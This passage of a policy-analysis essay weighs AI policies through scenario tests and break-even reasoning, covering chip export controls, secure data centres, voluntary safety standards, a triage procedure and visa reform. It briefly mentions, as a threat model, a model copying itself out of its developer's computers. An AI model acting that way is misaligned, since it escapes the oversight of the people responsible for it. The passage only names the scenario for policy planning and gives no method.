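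The researchers chose the 450 futures to cover the range of possibilities, regardless of how likely each one was, so the plan's failure in 120 of them doesn't mean it had a 27% chance of failing. But instead of having to forecast everything, the agency's managers could now concentrate on how likely the three conditions were to occur together, and whether that was likely enough to justify the cost of a different plan.

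Two figures measure how well a set of conditions describes a policy's failures. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that happen under those conditions, and *density* is the share of futures under those conditions in which the policy fails. Suppose the three conditions held in 100 of the 450 futures, and the plan failed in 80 of those 100 and in 120 futures overall. The density would be 80%, and the coverage would be 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. Low coverage suggests that the policy has another weakness not yet described.

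*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes this approach for frontier AI. It argues that plans built on a single forecast end in gridlock when people dispute the forecast, or in failure when it is wrong. The paper focuses mainly on the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. These policies commit a company to act when its own model crosses a danger threshold, but include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, no existing policy has a clear response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers and then fails to improve itself.

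The paper proposes a public registry of scenarios rather than running any policy through a set of futures. Companies and agencies would file what they would do in each scenario, what would trigger the response and what resources they would commit. Companies might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, since vague commitments leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

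Applying this method fully to AI policy would require a model of how developers and governments react to a rule and to each other. Water engineers can check their models of rivers and aquifers against decades of measurements. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI race, so a thousand computer runs might only make a few guesses about behaviour look more precise than they are.

### Writing out one future in detail

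A policy can be tested without a computer model by writing a scenario. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed such a test in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). Anyone proposing a policy would write out a plausible future in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next and whether everyone involved has already done whatever best serves their interests. Even a one-page scenario is better than none.

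Some proposals have no content. A person who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may be unable to say who would do what. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy. Governments retrained displaced workers after earlier waves of automation, but this time AI may be able to do the new jobs too. A plan to beat China in a race may not say what the US would do with a year's lead. Advocates of a treaty may forget that its members will look for ways out of it. Some measures don't address the main danger, as the essay argues about liability law in a race between secretive developers.

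The group found an inconsistency in its own plans this way. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. The group added an earlier crash programme to develop that technology, and this changed which policies it wanted governments to adopt now.

They also describe the method's drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and readers can't tell which details matter, so they may argue about trivial ones. The scenario's writers may become more confident while remaining confused about the parts they skipped. Perhaps the biggest risk is fixing on one scenario, because even a best guess about the future may be unlikely. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening in full. People also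 tend to rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The group therefore recommends outside reviewers and several scenarios with different starting conditions. One commenter added that some leaders act from ego or whim, so a future where everyone follows their incentives is less realistic than it sounds.

AI Futures Project treats the test as a minimum standard and accepts that a policy can pass it and still be bad overall. This matters a great deal when it is unclear whether a policy does more good than harm, since almost any policy helps in some plausible future. Someone also has to write an equally careful story about a future in which the policy makes things worse.

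### The British government's five scenarios

Officials can use published scenarios instead of writing their own. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, based on six uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its security, how widely people use it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. AI progress slows in two scenarios and continues in two others. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task while competing developers neglect safety.

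For the first edition, the office took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office deliberately left any response by the British government out of the scenarios, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change.

Using five futures reduces the danger of focusing on only one. But the office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so officials can't judge a policy just by counting the scenarios in which it helps. A policy that helped in four scenarios but did harm in Take-Off could easily be harmful overall, because the stakes are highest in Take-Off.

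A policy can also change which future arrives, and a fixed set of scenarios doesn't capture this well. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of American export controls. Tightening or loosening them makes it harder or easier for China to catch up, which affects whether China decides to race.

### Chip export controls in four futures

The US restricts sales to China of the most powerful chips for training and running AI. It introduced sweeping controls in October 2022. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how an early concern about misuse of AI in general narrowed into an effort to slow China down. In his guest essay of December 2025, Marsh listed these controls among five policies that others had advocated but he was unsure about. He reported that opinions within AI Futures also differed.

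| Policy | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | China has less computing power | Smuggling increases, and China builds up its own chip industry |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | China takes longer to make its own chips | China's equipment makers improve faster in the long run |
| Data centres secure against foreign governments | Rivals can't steal AI models | Dangerous progress is easier to hide, and racing pays better |
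| Preparing to sabotage rival data centres | The US gains a lead that it could use to get a deal | Rivals harden their sites or attack first |
| A government "Manhattan Project" for AI | American companies stop racing each other | Power becomes concentrated, or the government manages the project badly |

Marsh focuses mainly on an agreement between the US and China to slow AI development, which he considers far safer than any race. Negotiators on each side will compare a deal with what they could expect without one. Export controls improve US prospects without a deal and worsen China's, so China has more reason to want a deal and the US has less. If China is the reluctant side, the controls may help. If both sides are already interested, making the race safer for the US could prevent a deal. Marsh therefore sees "significant sign-uncertainty" in the controls' effect.

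In a simple bargaining model, controls make a deal between the US and China easier when they hurt China's prospects in a race more than they improve America's. Suppose a deal would create 100 units of benefit to divide, while a race would be worth 40 to the US and 30 to China. Both would accept any division that gives the US more than 40 and China more than 30, which leaves 30 units to bargain over. If controls raise the US figure to 60 and lower China's to 20, only 20 units remain, and a deal becomes harder. If they instead raise the US figure to 45 and lower China's to 10, 45 units remain, and a deal becomes easier.

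The table below applies these arguments to four futures. The signs show effects on the probability of an AI catastrophe, including a war over AI, compared with unrestricted sale of the same chips. They are judgements based on Marsh's reasons, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Time until AI far surpasses humans | Do the US and China seek a deal? | Main effect of chip controls | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
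| Short (a few years) | No | China is further behind, so American developers can afford to spend more time on safety | Positive, if they do so |
| Short | Yes | China is keener on a deal, the US is less keen, and smuggled chips complicate inspection | Unclear |
| Long (ten years or more) | No | China develops its own chips and the controls lose their force | Around zero, perhaps negative |
| Long | Yes | More chips exist outside American supply chains, so a deal is harder to verify | Probably negative |

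A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that unless superintelligence is imminent, strict controls may fail while needlessly shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But it also claimed that AI progress had levelled off, which is now plainly wrong. The Government Office for Science cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI completes about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Short timelines, where the case for controls is strongest, therefore deserve more weight than Brookings gave them.

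### Leaks, reversals and the compute gap

The US has changed its chip export controls several times, so the evidence concerns controls that were neither stable nor well enforced. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that in April 2025 the US halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and let them resume three months later. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the stronger H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticizes the US for sending "mixed signals" about its aims, because Congress was considering tighter limits on cloud access just as the administration reopened chip sales.

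Both routes narrowed in November 2026. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 19 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. Suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences or cut off access. Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping at the time, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), so there may soon be some evidence on whether pressure helps or hinders an agreement.

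Smuggling has turned out to be substantial. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, as *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip and its supporting equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips.

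This supports Marsh's prediction that controls would encourage smuggling, but smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from inspectors. Most AI chips are useful only in large data centres, which use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), AI Futures estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to become dangerous. AI Futures' own plan depends on these estimates. If they are roughly right, smuggling makes a deal harder to verify but doesn't rule one out.

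China's own chip production was still small in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In December Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours the controls, forecast that Huawei's output of AI computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. On those figures, the compute gap was widening, mainly because Nvidia was growing so fast. But Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls are now giving Huawei and its rival Cambricon a large home market without Nvidia, which subsidies never could. Not all of this is due to the controls, because Beijing has had a national chip fund since 2014.

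The gap in AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China, short of computing power largely because of the controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap, near-frontier models whose weights anyone can download. If so, controls meant to keep powerful AI away from one rival may have encouraged that rival to give it to everyone, irreversibly, which is a harm that isn't on Marsh's list. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights, so it's hard to say how much of this the controls caused.

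### Would looser controls be safer?

The AI company Anthropic makes the best-known case for the controls. It calls them "incredibly successful" and argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). It therefore sees leaks as a reason to enforce the controls better. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and would gain from stricter rules, but its reasoning fits the evidence on smuggling at least as well as the critics' does.

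Keeping the controls also preserves more options, because the US can lift them at any time but can't take back chips it has sold. And repeal would not restore the situation of 2022. China would be very unlikely to abandon its chip industry in response to another reversal by a president who had reversed the policy before, so repeal would give up the benefit of the controls without undoing much of the harm that Marsh feared.

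The weakest part of the case is the assumption that the US would use its lead to make AI safer. If American developers go as fast as they can regardless, a longer lead over China does little to reduce the danger from their own systems.

A break-even calculation shows how much the possible loss of a deal matters. Suppose controls reduce the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, unless they prevent a deal that would otherwise have happened, in which case they raise it by 4 points. They do net harm if the chance that they prevent a deal is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%. The AI Futures team puts the chance of a deal like the one it recommends at 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. On these assumptions, the controls would be harmful only if removing them added more than 20 percentage points to the chance of a deal, which seems unlikely.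 But if losing the deal raised the risk by 20 points instead of 4, the threshold would be only about 5%, and it would again be unclear whether the controls do net harm. So the more someone expects a deal to reduce the risk, the more reason they have to worry about the controls.

The controls could also be redesigned, which is the next step in robust decision making after a policy fails a test. Marsh would prefer to let China buy chips with built-in ways to verify their location or use. This gives up some of the American advantage in a short race, but it reduces the demand for smuggled chips and makes a later deal easier to check. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that export enforcement would be a chance to test such tools before an agreement depends on them. Marsh also finds controls on chip-making equipment somewhat more promising than controls on chips because,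 at least at first, they slow China's own production instead of encouraging it.

### Secure data centres

Marsh also has doubts about securing data centres to "SL5", a level of security meant to withstand the most capable governments. He accepts that it would massively reduce the risk of AI models being stolen, but writes that "bad security is kind of like transparency". If outsiders can't see in, a company could automate its own research and make very rapid progress in secret. Good security would also give developers more reason to rush ahead, because they would no longer expect rivals to steal their models.

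A government could fairly easily fix the first problem by requiring companies to tell inspectors about their research in return for permission to run a highly secure site. This could keep most of the benefits of both security and inspection. Espionage is a poor substitute for inspection because it informs only the spies, who have no duty to warn anyone. The effect on racing is harder to remove, but weak security also lets a reckless rival steal a dangerous model instead of building one, and this seems the larger risk.

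### Did *AI 2040* change the verdicts?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the detailed scenario it had promised. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the US and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both countries publish their AI research, put new chips in data centres that the other side can inspect, and arrange for those data centres to be destroyed if the deal collapses.

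The data centres in the scenario largely resolve Marsh's worry about security, because they are both transparent and hard to steal from. The public can see how companies train their models, but the cable out of the building is too slow to carry a stolen model. At 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying 10 terabytes would take about 32 years. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that "more security is better", and the scenario shows that he means security combined with openness about research.

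The scenario does much less to settle the argument over export controls. In the story, China accepts a deal partly because it is losing the race, and the US keeps an advantage in computing power in exchange for sharing its research. Both details support the view that pressure on China helps. But Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario is designed so that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their interests. Marsh feared that a comfortable lead would make the US lose interest in a deal, and a story about an ideally wise American government can't test that. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more generally that a policy can't be stress-tested by assuming the political change it depends on.

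Kokotajlo's own advice doesn't commit him to a view on whether export controls do net good or net harm. He told 80,000 Hours that the US should "either enforce or repeal the export controls", which fits the evidence that leaky controls encourage smuggling and self-sufficiency without denying China many chips. He told Lawfare that he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until China agrees to a deal, and that he now thinks serious American regulation should come first. He also believes that Chinese progress relies heavily on copying American progress, so slowing the US would slow China too. If he is right, the US needs export controls less than their defenders suppose, because it could slow down for safety without losing much of its lead.

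## How can proposals be sorted step by step?

Lawmakers in American states introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). People who judge AI policies have to decide fairly quickly which to back, which to fix and which to leave alone, and few have time for a full impact assessment or a computer model of the future.

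The seven steps below combine the checklist of backfires, the decision rules and the scenario tests into one procedure that a small group can follow without special tools. Nobody has tried the combined procedure on a large set of policies, and its results can be no better than the evidence used.

1. Say who must do what, compared with which baseline, and for which outcome. Curl and Rozenshtein advise naming the harm and the actor first, because "AI legislation" covers everything from deepfakes to rogue systems and can target anyone from chip makers to end users. If two people would draft different bills from the same proposal, it isn't ready to judge.
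2. List the ways the policy could help. Then go through the checklist, and for every "yes" write down a harmful path, including who would behave differently and what they would gain.
3. Put a rough range on the size and likelihood of each effect, and work out the break-even probability of harm.
4. Check the sign in several futures, including at least one in which the policy ought to do badly.
5. Look for a change in the design that removes the harmful path and keeps most of the benefit.
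6. Ask whether anyone can learn the deciding fact before the chance to act has passed, and whether anyone can undo the policy.
7. Assign one of the five classes, and name the fact that would change the verdict.

Redesign comes before research because removing a flaw is often easier than measuring it. The safe harbor agreements for woodpeckers removed landowners' reason to fell trees early, and officials didn't first have to find out how many trees landowners were felling.

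### Rules for the five classes

Start at the top of the table and stop at the first class that fits.

| Class | When it applies | Advocate | Funder | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustly good | The chance of harm is below break-even in every future that informed analysts take seriously, and any harm would be small or reversible | Draft it and campaign for it | Pay for drafting and advocacy | Adopt it and monitor the results |
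| Good if redesigned | It fails that test as proposed but would pass with a specific change | Campaign only for the changed version | Pay for the redesign | Write the change into the text |
| Likely harmful | The chance of harm is above break-even across the plausible range, and no redesign would fix it | Drop it or oppose it | Look for alternatives | Reject it |
| Test first | The estimates fall on both sides of break-even, but a study or pilot could settle the matter in time | Ask for the pilot | Pay for the study | Run it, with a date for the decision |
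| Sign unclear | The estimates fall on both sides, and nothing can settle the matter in time | Don't campaign | Pay for research on the underlying question | If a vote is unavoidable, say which decision rule it rests on |

A policy that meets the numerical criteria but could do severe and permanent damage isn't robustly good, because people's estimates of rare disasters are their least reliable. It needs to be redesigned or tested, and if neither is possible, it counts as "sign unclear". A legislator may still vote for such a policy because its expected value is positive, but an advocate with a limited budget can usually find something better to promote.

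### Voluntary safety standards: what would companies do?

The reader who gave quick verdicts on the 2025 list feared that industry standards would create a false sense of security. "Follow best practices" is too vague to judge. A more specific version would have every developer of frontier AI publish a safety standard that it writes itself, can revise at any time and reports on as it sees fit. The outcome to judge it by is the number of serious accidents that frontier AI causes over the next five years. The baseline has to include what companies would do unprompted and the laws already in force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must supply one to regulators. A new standard therefore adds something only if it goes further than these rules or applies to companies that they don't cover.

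The standard could help by bringing careless companies up to the level of careful ones and by giving outsiders a text to hold companies to. How much it helps depends on whether companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 companies against eight promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. It split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

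Companies mostly kept the promises that suited them. All 16 published what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing safety information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right, because no company scored above 67%.)

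These scores could be too low, since a company may protect its models well without disclosing how. But they probably overstate the promises' effect, because they also count what companies would have done anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better.

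Later promises have a similar record. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but eight of the 20 signatories had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

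None of this shows whether such standards reduce accidents. The best evidence on that question comes from Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the chemical industry adopted after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 killed thousands of people in India. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 American plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline.

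Yet the same programme seems to have made plants safer. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that membership cut serious accidents by 69%, from 4.3 to 1.3 a year per 100 plants. This result is fragile because it is significant only at the 10% level and depends entirely on a statistical correction for the kind of firm that joined. Before that correction, members had more accidents than non-members (1.6 against 1.1 per 100 plants).

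If both results are right, the likely explanation is cost. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability bills, and much of the improvement can come from senior managers paying attention. Cutting pollution takes expensive equipment, and several of the pollutants were unregulated in those years. A voluntary AI standard would probably also improve safety where accidents cost the developer money, but do much less about catastrophes that would mainly harm other people.

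### Voluntary safety standards: could they do harm?

Two questions on the checklist get a clear "yes". A company can win credit for signing without changing anything, and other people may take more risks because they feel protected. Most importantly, voters and legislators may decide that a law is no longer necessary.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this path in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about a fairly modest voluntary programme made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so persuading the last few developers to sign could make this problem worse.

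Something similar may be happening in AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a White House agreement on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026, and that the US will stick to self-regulation for major developers. But the administration already preferred self-regulation, so the pledge may have resulted from that preference rather than caused it.

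Suppose frontier AI would otherwise cause 100 serious accidents over the five years. Given the patchy compliance, a voluntary standard might prevent 2 to 10 of them. If it also leads legislators to shelve a binding law, the loss might be the 20 to 40 accidents that the law would have prevented. Taking the middle of each range, and writing *p* for the chance that the standard displaces the law, the expected number of accidents prevented is

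6 − (30 × *p*),

which falls to zero at *p* = 20%. At the extremes of the ranges, the break-even point could be as low as 2 ÷ 40 = 5% or as high as 10 ÷ 20 = 50%. These are illustrative figures. Nobody has measured how often a pledge displaces a law, and it would be hard to argue with someone who put the chance at 5% or with someone who put it at 30%.

The sign also changes from one future to another.

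| Future | What an unchecked standard does | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| No binding law is likely for years | It is the only restraint on many companies | Slightly positive |
| A binding law is close to passing | It gives wavering legislators a reason to wait | Probably negative |
| A law already requires companies to follow their own standards | It supplies technical detail, but companies have a reason to promise little | Around zero or slightly positive |
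| Competition between developers intensifies | Companies weaken the promises when people most need them | Around zero, or negative if officials relied on them |

The third row describes a real problem, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to write a vague one. The fourth row is consistent with the retreat from commitments to pause. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure their risk relative to that of competitors, so their standards could all fall without any of them breaking a promise.

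### Voluntary safety standards: the verdict

The best redesign would make the standard part of a law instead of a substitute for one. Legislators would set the minimum that every company's standard must contain, and the industry would supply the details. This deals with the displacement problem because the law already exists, and with the vagueness problem because a company can't promise less than the minimum. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran similarly think that self-regulation in the chemical industry works best as a complement to regulation.

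The minimum could be much higher than what most companies now promise. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% on Stelling and colleagues' scale, three times the median. The wording of the promises matters too. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) describes how Darnall and Sides reviewed nine earlier studies and found that voluntary environmental programmes fell short of expectations. It also links better performance to specific and challenging goals.

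Outside checks are the other obvious improvement, but there is less evidence for them than one might expect. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants, perhaps because an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure without changing what it emits. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, although serious accidents are rare enough that its study of 1,136 plants could have missed a moderate improvement.

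Testing the product itself might work better. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine or expel American stockbrokers and that a government agency supervises. Without similar powers, an AI body would only be setting another voluntary standard.

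Researchers could learn within a year whether companies were keeping a new promise, especially if each company had to publish a report after six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Finding out whether promises displace laws would take longer. Someone could repeat the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues with AI pledges in a few months, but those experiments measure what people say they want, not how legislators vote. Reversibility also counts against the policy, because a company can abandon its promise overnight, while a parliament that misses a chance to legislate may not get another for years.

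Voluntary standards therefore belong in the class "good if redesigned". Advocates should ask for a legal minimum and for tests that a model can fail, and should not count a signature as a success. It is unclear whether standards that nobody checks do net good or net harm on their own, so the reader's pessimism was reasonable, though it went too far if it covered every kind of standard. Good evidence that pledges hardly ever influence legislation would suggest that even unchecked standards do slight net good. Evidence that outside testing changes as little in AI as certification did in chemicals would count against the redesigned version.

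### Does triage favour the status quo?

A method that looks for ways a policy could do harm seems bound to favour doing nothing. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) describes a related mistake, which the economist Harold Demsetz identified in 1969. People notice that reality falls short of an ideal and conclude that some alternative must be better, without examining the alternative's faults. Zhang mainly criticises supporters of regulation for this, but people who reject a rule for being imperfect make the same mistake if they never ask what harm its absence does.

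The remedy is to put "do nothing" through the same steps, with its own harmful paths and range of outcomes. In the example above, doing nothing means 100 serious accidents. Some bias will probably remain, because people hurt by a new rule can point to it, while people who would have been saved by a rule that was never made seldom know it. When the evidence is evenly balanced, officials shouldn't automatically leave things as they are.

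Others will object that a clever critic can make any policy's sign look unclear by inventing enough ways for it to go wrong. The arithmetic supports them. Ten independent stories, each with a 3% chance of coming true, give a

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

chance that at least one does, which is enough to cross a 20% break-even point. But the starting estimate of a few per cent for past measures covers every path put together, so all the speculative stories about a policy should share a few percentage points between them. A higher figure needs a specific path with evidence that people respond strongly to the incentive, such as the experiments on voluntary programmes. Critics also have to search as hard for unexpected benefits as for unexpected harms.

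### Can opponents use it to stall?

Opponents of a rule could keep delaying it by asking for more studies. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends "strategic forbearance" on AI, which means relying on existing laws while evidence accumulates. It cites the "option value" of waiting before imposing irreversible costs. But waiting has that value only if it produces useful evidence in time to act on it.

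Anyone who wants to put a policy in the "test first" class should therefore have to name the fact in question, the study that would establish it, the date the results are due and the result that would change their mind. If they can't, the policy goes straight into one of the other classes. Policies in the "robustly good" class shouldn't wait. LawAI, the institute that published *Radical Optionality*, argues that governments should "aggressively implement" measures that make AI meaningfully safer without hindering innovation much. Opponents will dispute which measures those are, but they will have to explain how a measure could do harm, and other people can check that explanation.

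### How well do people agree when they rate policies?

If two competent groups followed the steps and reached different verdicts, the method would add little to personal opinion. No published study seems to have measured how much people agree on whether a range of AI laws do net good or net harm, but three pieces of evidence come close.

In a 2023 survey about 50 safety practices for AI laboratories, an average of 85% of respondents agreed that laboratories should follow each one, and only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement (GovAI, *New Survey*). Only 16% disagreed with even the most disputed practice, avoiding sudden jumps in capability. This agreement is impressive, but it is easier to endorse a practice than a law requiring it. Someone can think that laboratories ought to commission outside audits and still doubt that mandating them would do more good than harm.

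Another survey from the same year asked directly whether a plan would do net good. An officer at a large funder planned to pay for better measurements of what AI can do, which could inform safety policy but could also speed up AI development. She described the plan and its risks to 47 senior people working on AI risk. Of the 30 who replied, 25 thought it would do net good or leaned that way, one leaned towards net harm and four had no idea. Eleven had felt torn at first. The funder's influence probably inflated the agreement, since the officer chose the respondents herself, the survey was not anonymous, and she began her message by saying that she wanted to launch the programme.

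Agreement was lower on a question that sounds purely factual. When two of the researchers in Wang and colleagues' team separately judged whether each company had met each part of its promises, they agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 75.6%. If each of them said "yes" about 53% of the time, which was the final average, they would have agreed on about

0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 50%

by luck alone. They therefore got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the promises, such as a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

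This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people judging different versions of a policy, which a precise specification at the start can prevent. For the rest, at least two people should work through the steps separately and then find where their answers diverge. If they differ over the chance of harm, their two figures become the ends of the plausible range. The disagreement affects the verdict only if the figures fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. In that case, whether the policy does net good or net harm is unclear to informed people, and the verdict should reflect that.

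### A tool that scores the text of a policy

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer program that applies the same rules to every policy document. It scores each document on five subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. Each subject has its own list of weighted items. The team developed the 31 items from 91 existing policies and interviews with 24 experts. For example, testing requirements make up 25% of the safety score and whistleblower protections 10%.

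The program splits a document into overlapping 200-word passages. It uses an AI model to turn each passage, and the definition of each item, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each item, it then records how closely the best-matching passage resembles the definition. The team also ran the program on another 883 American documents, too many for a group of experts to read closely.

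The scores show what a document is about, not what it would do. The program does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption, so a bill to tighten export controls and a bill to abolish them could get similar scores. Carvão and colleagues say that they measure relevance and leave users to judge whether a policy's effects are good or bad. The scores are also a rather blunt measure of relevance, since most fall between 40 and 65 out of 100. The 20 policies the team chose as models of safety legislation scored slightly higher on national security (54.7 on average) than on safety (53.3).

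Scoring with a chatbot would be less consistent. The team gave six commercial AI models the same instructions and got very different answers. For the AI provisions of an American defence act, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a national security score of 71 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 39. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini gave 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the team's program gave 50 and 39.

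Triage doesn't show how much of a bill is about each of the five subjects, and it can't cover hundreds of bills at once. A legislator's staff could use the program to find every bill that mentions outside testing or whistleblowers, along with the relevant passages. They would still have to work out how developers would respond to each bill.

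## Would easier visas for AI researchers reduce risk or add to it?

The reader who gave quick verdicts on the 2025 list thought espionage made it hard to tell whether visa reform would do net good or net harm. Espionage is a real concern, but it matters less than whether American developers would use a longer lead over China to make AI safer.

### The proposal and the rules it would change

The list's author wanted the US to admit more AI researchers but left others to work out who would qualify, for which visa, and which agency would decide. Suppose Congress created 1,000 visas a year for people an American company, university or non-profit wants to hire for AI research. Applicants would need a doctorate or comparable published work. The policy would reduce risk if it made an AI catastrophe over the next ten years less likely than it would be under the current visa system, which changed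 a lot in 2025 and 2026.

The main route for skilled workers is the H-1B, a temporary visa that an employer requests for a particular person. Congress allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and a lottery decides who gets them when employers ask for more. Everyone in the lottery used to have the same chance, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Homeland Security Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*. Under the new rules, candidates at the lowest of four wage levels get one entry and those at the highest get four, according to National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026). A leading AI company can usually pay a high enough salary to get four entries, but a start-up that pays mostly in shares may not be able to.

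In September 2025 President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, through the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). Twenty states sued, and a federal judge ruled for them in June 2026. The judge considered the fee a tax, which only Congress can impose, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In July an appeals court refused to revive the fee while it considers the case. Trump extended the policy for another year in September, but the government still could not collect the fee, and the appeal will probably run into 2027, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2026). Other federal courts have disagreed about the fee, National Law Review notes, so the Supreme Court may have to settle it.

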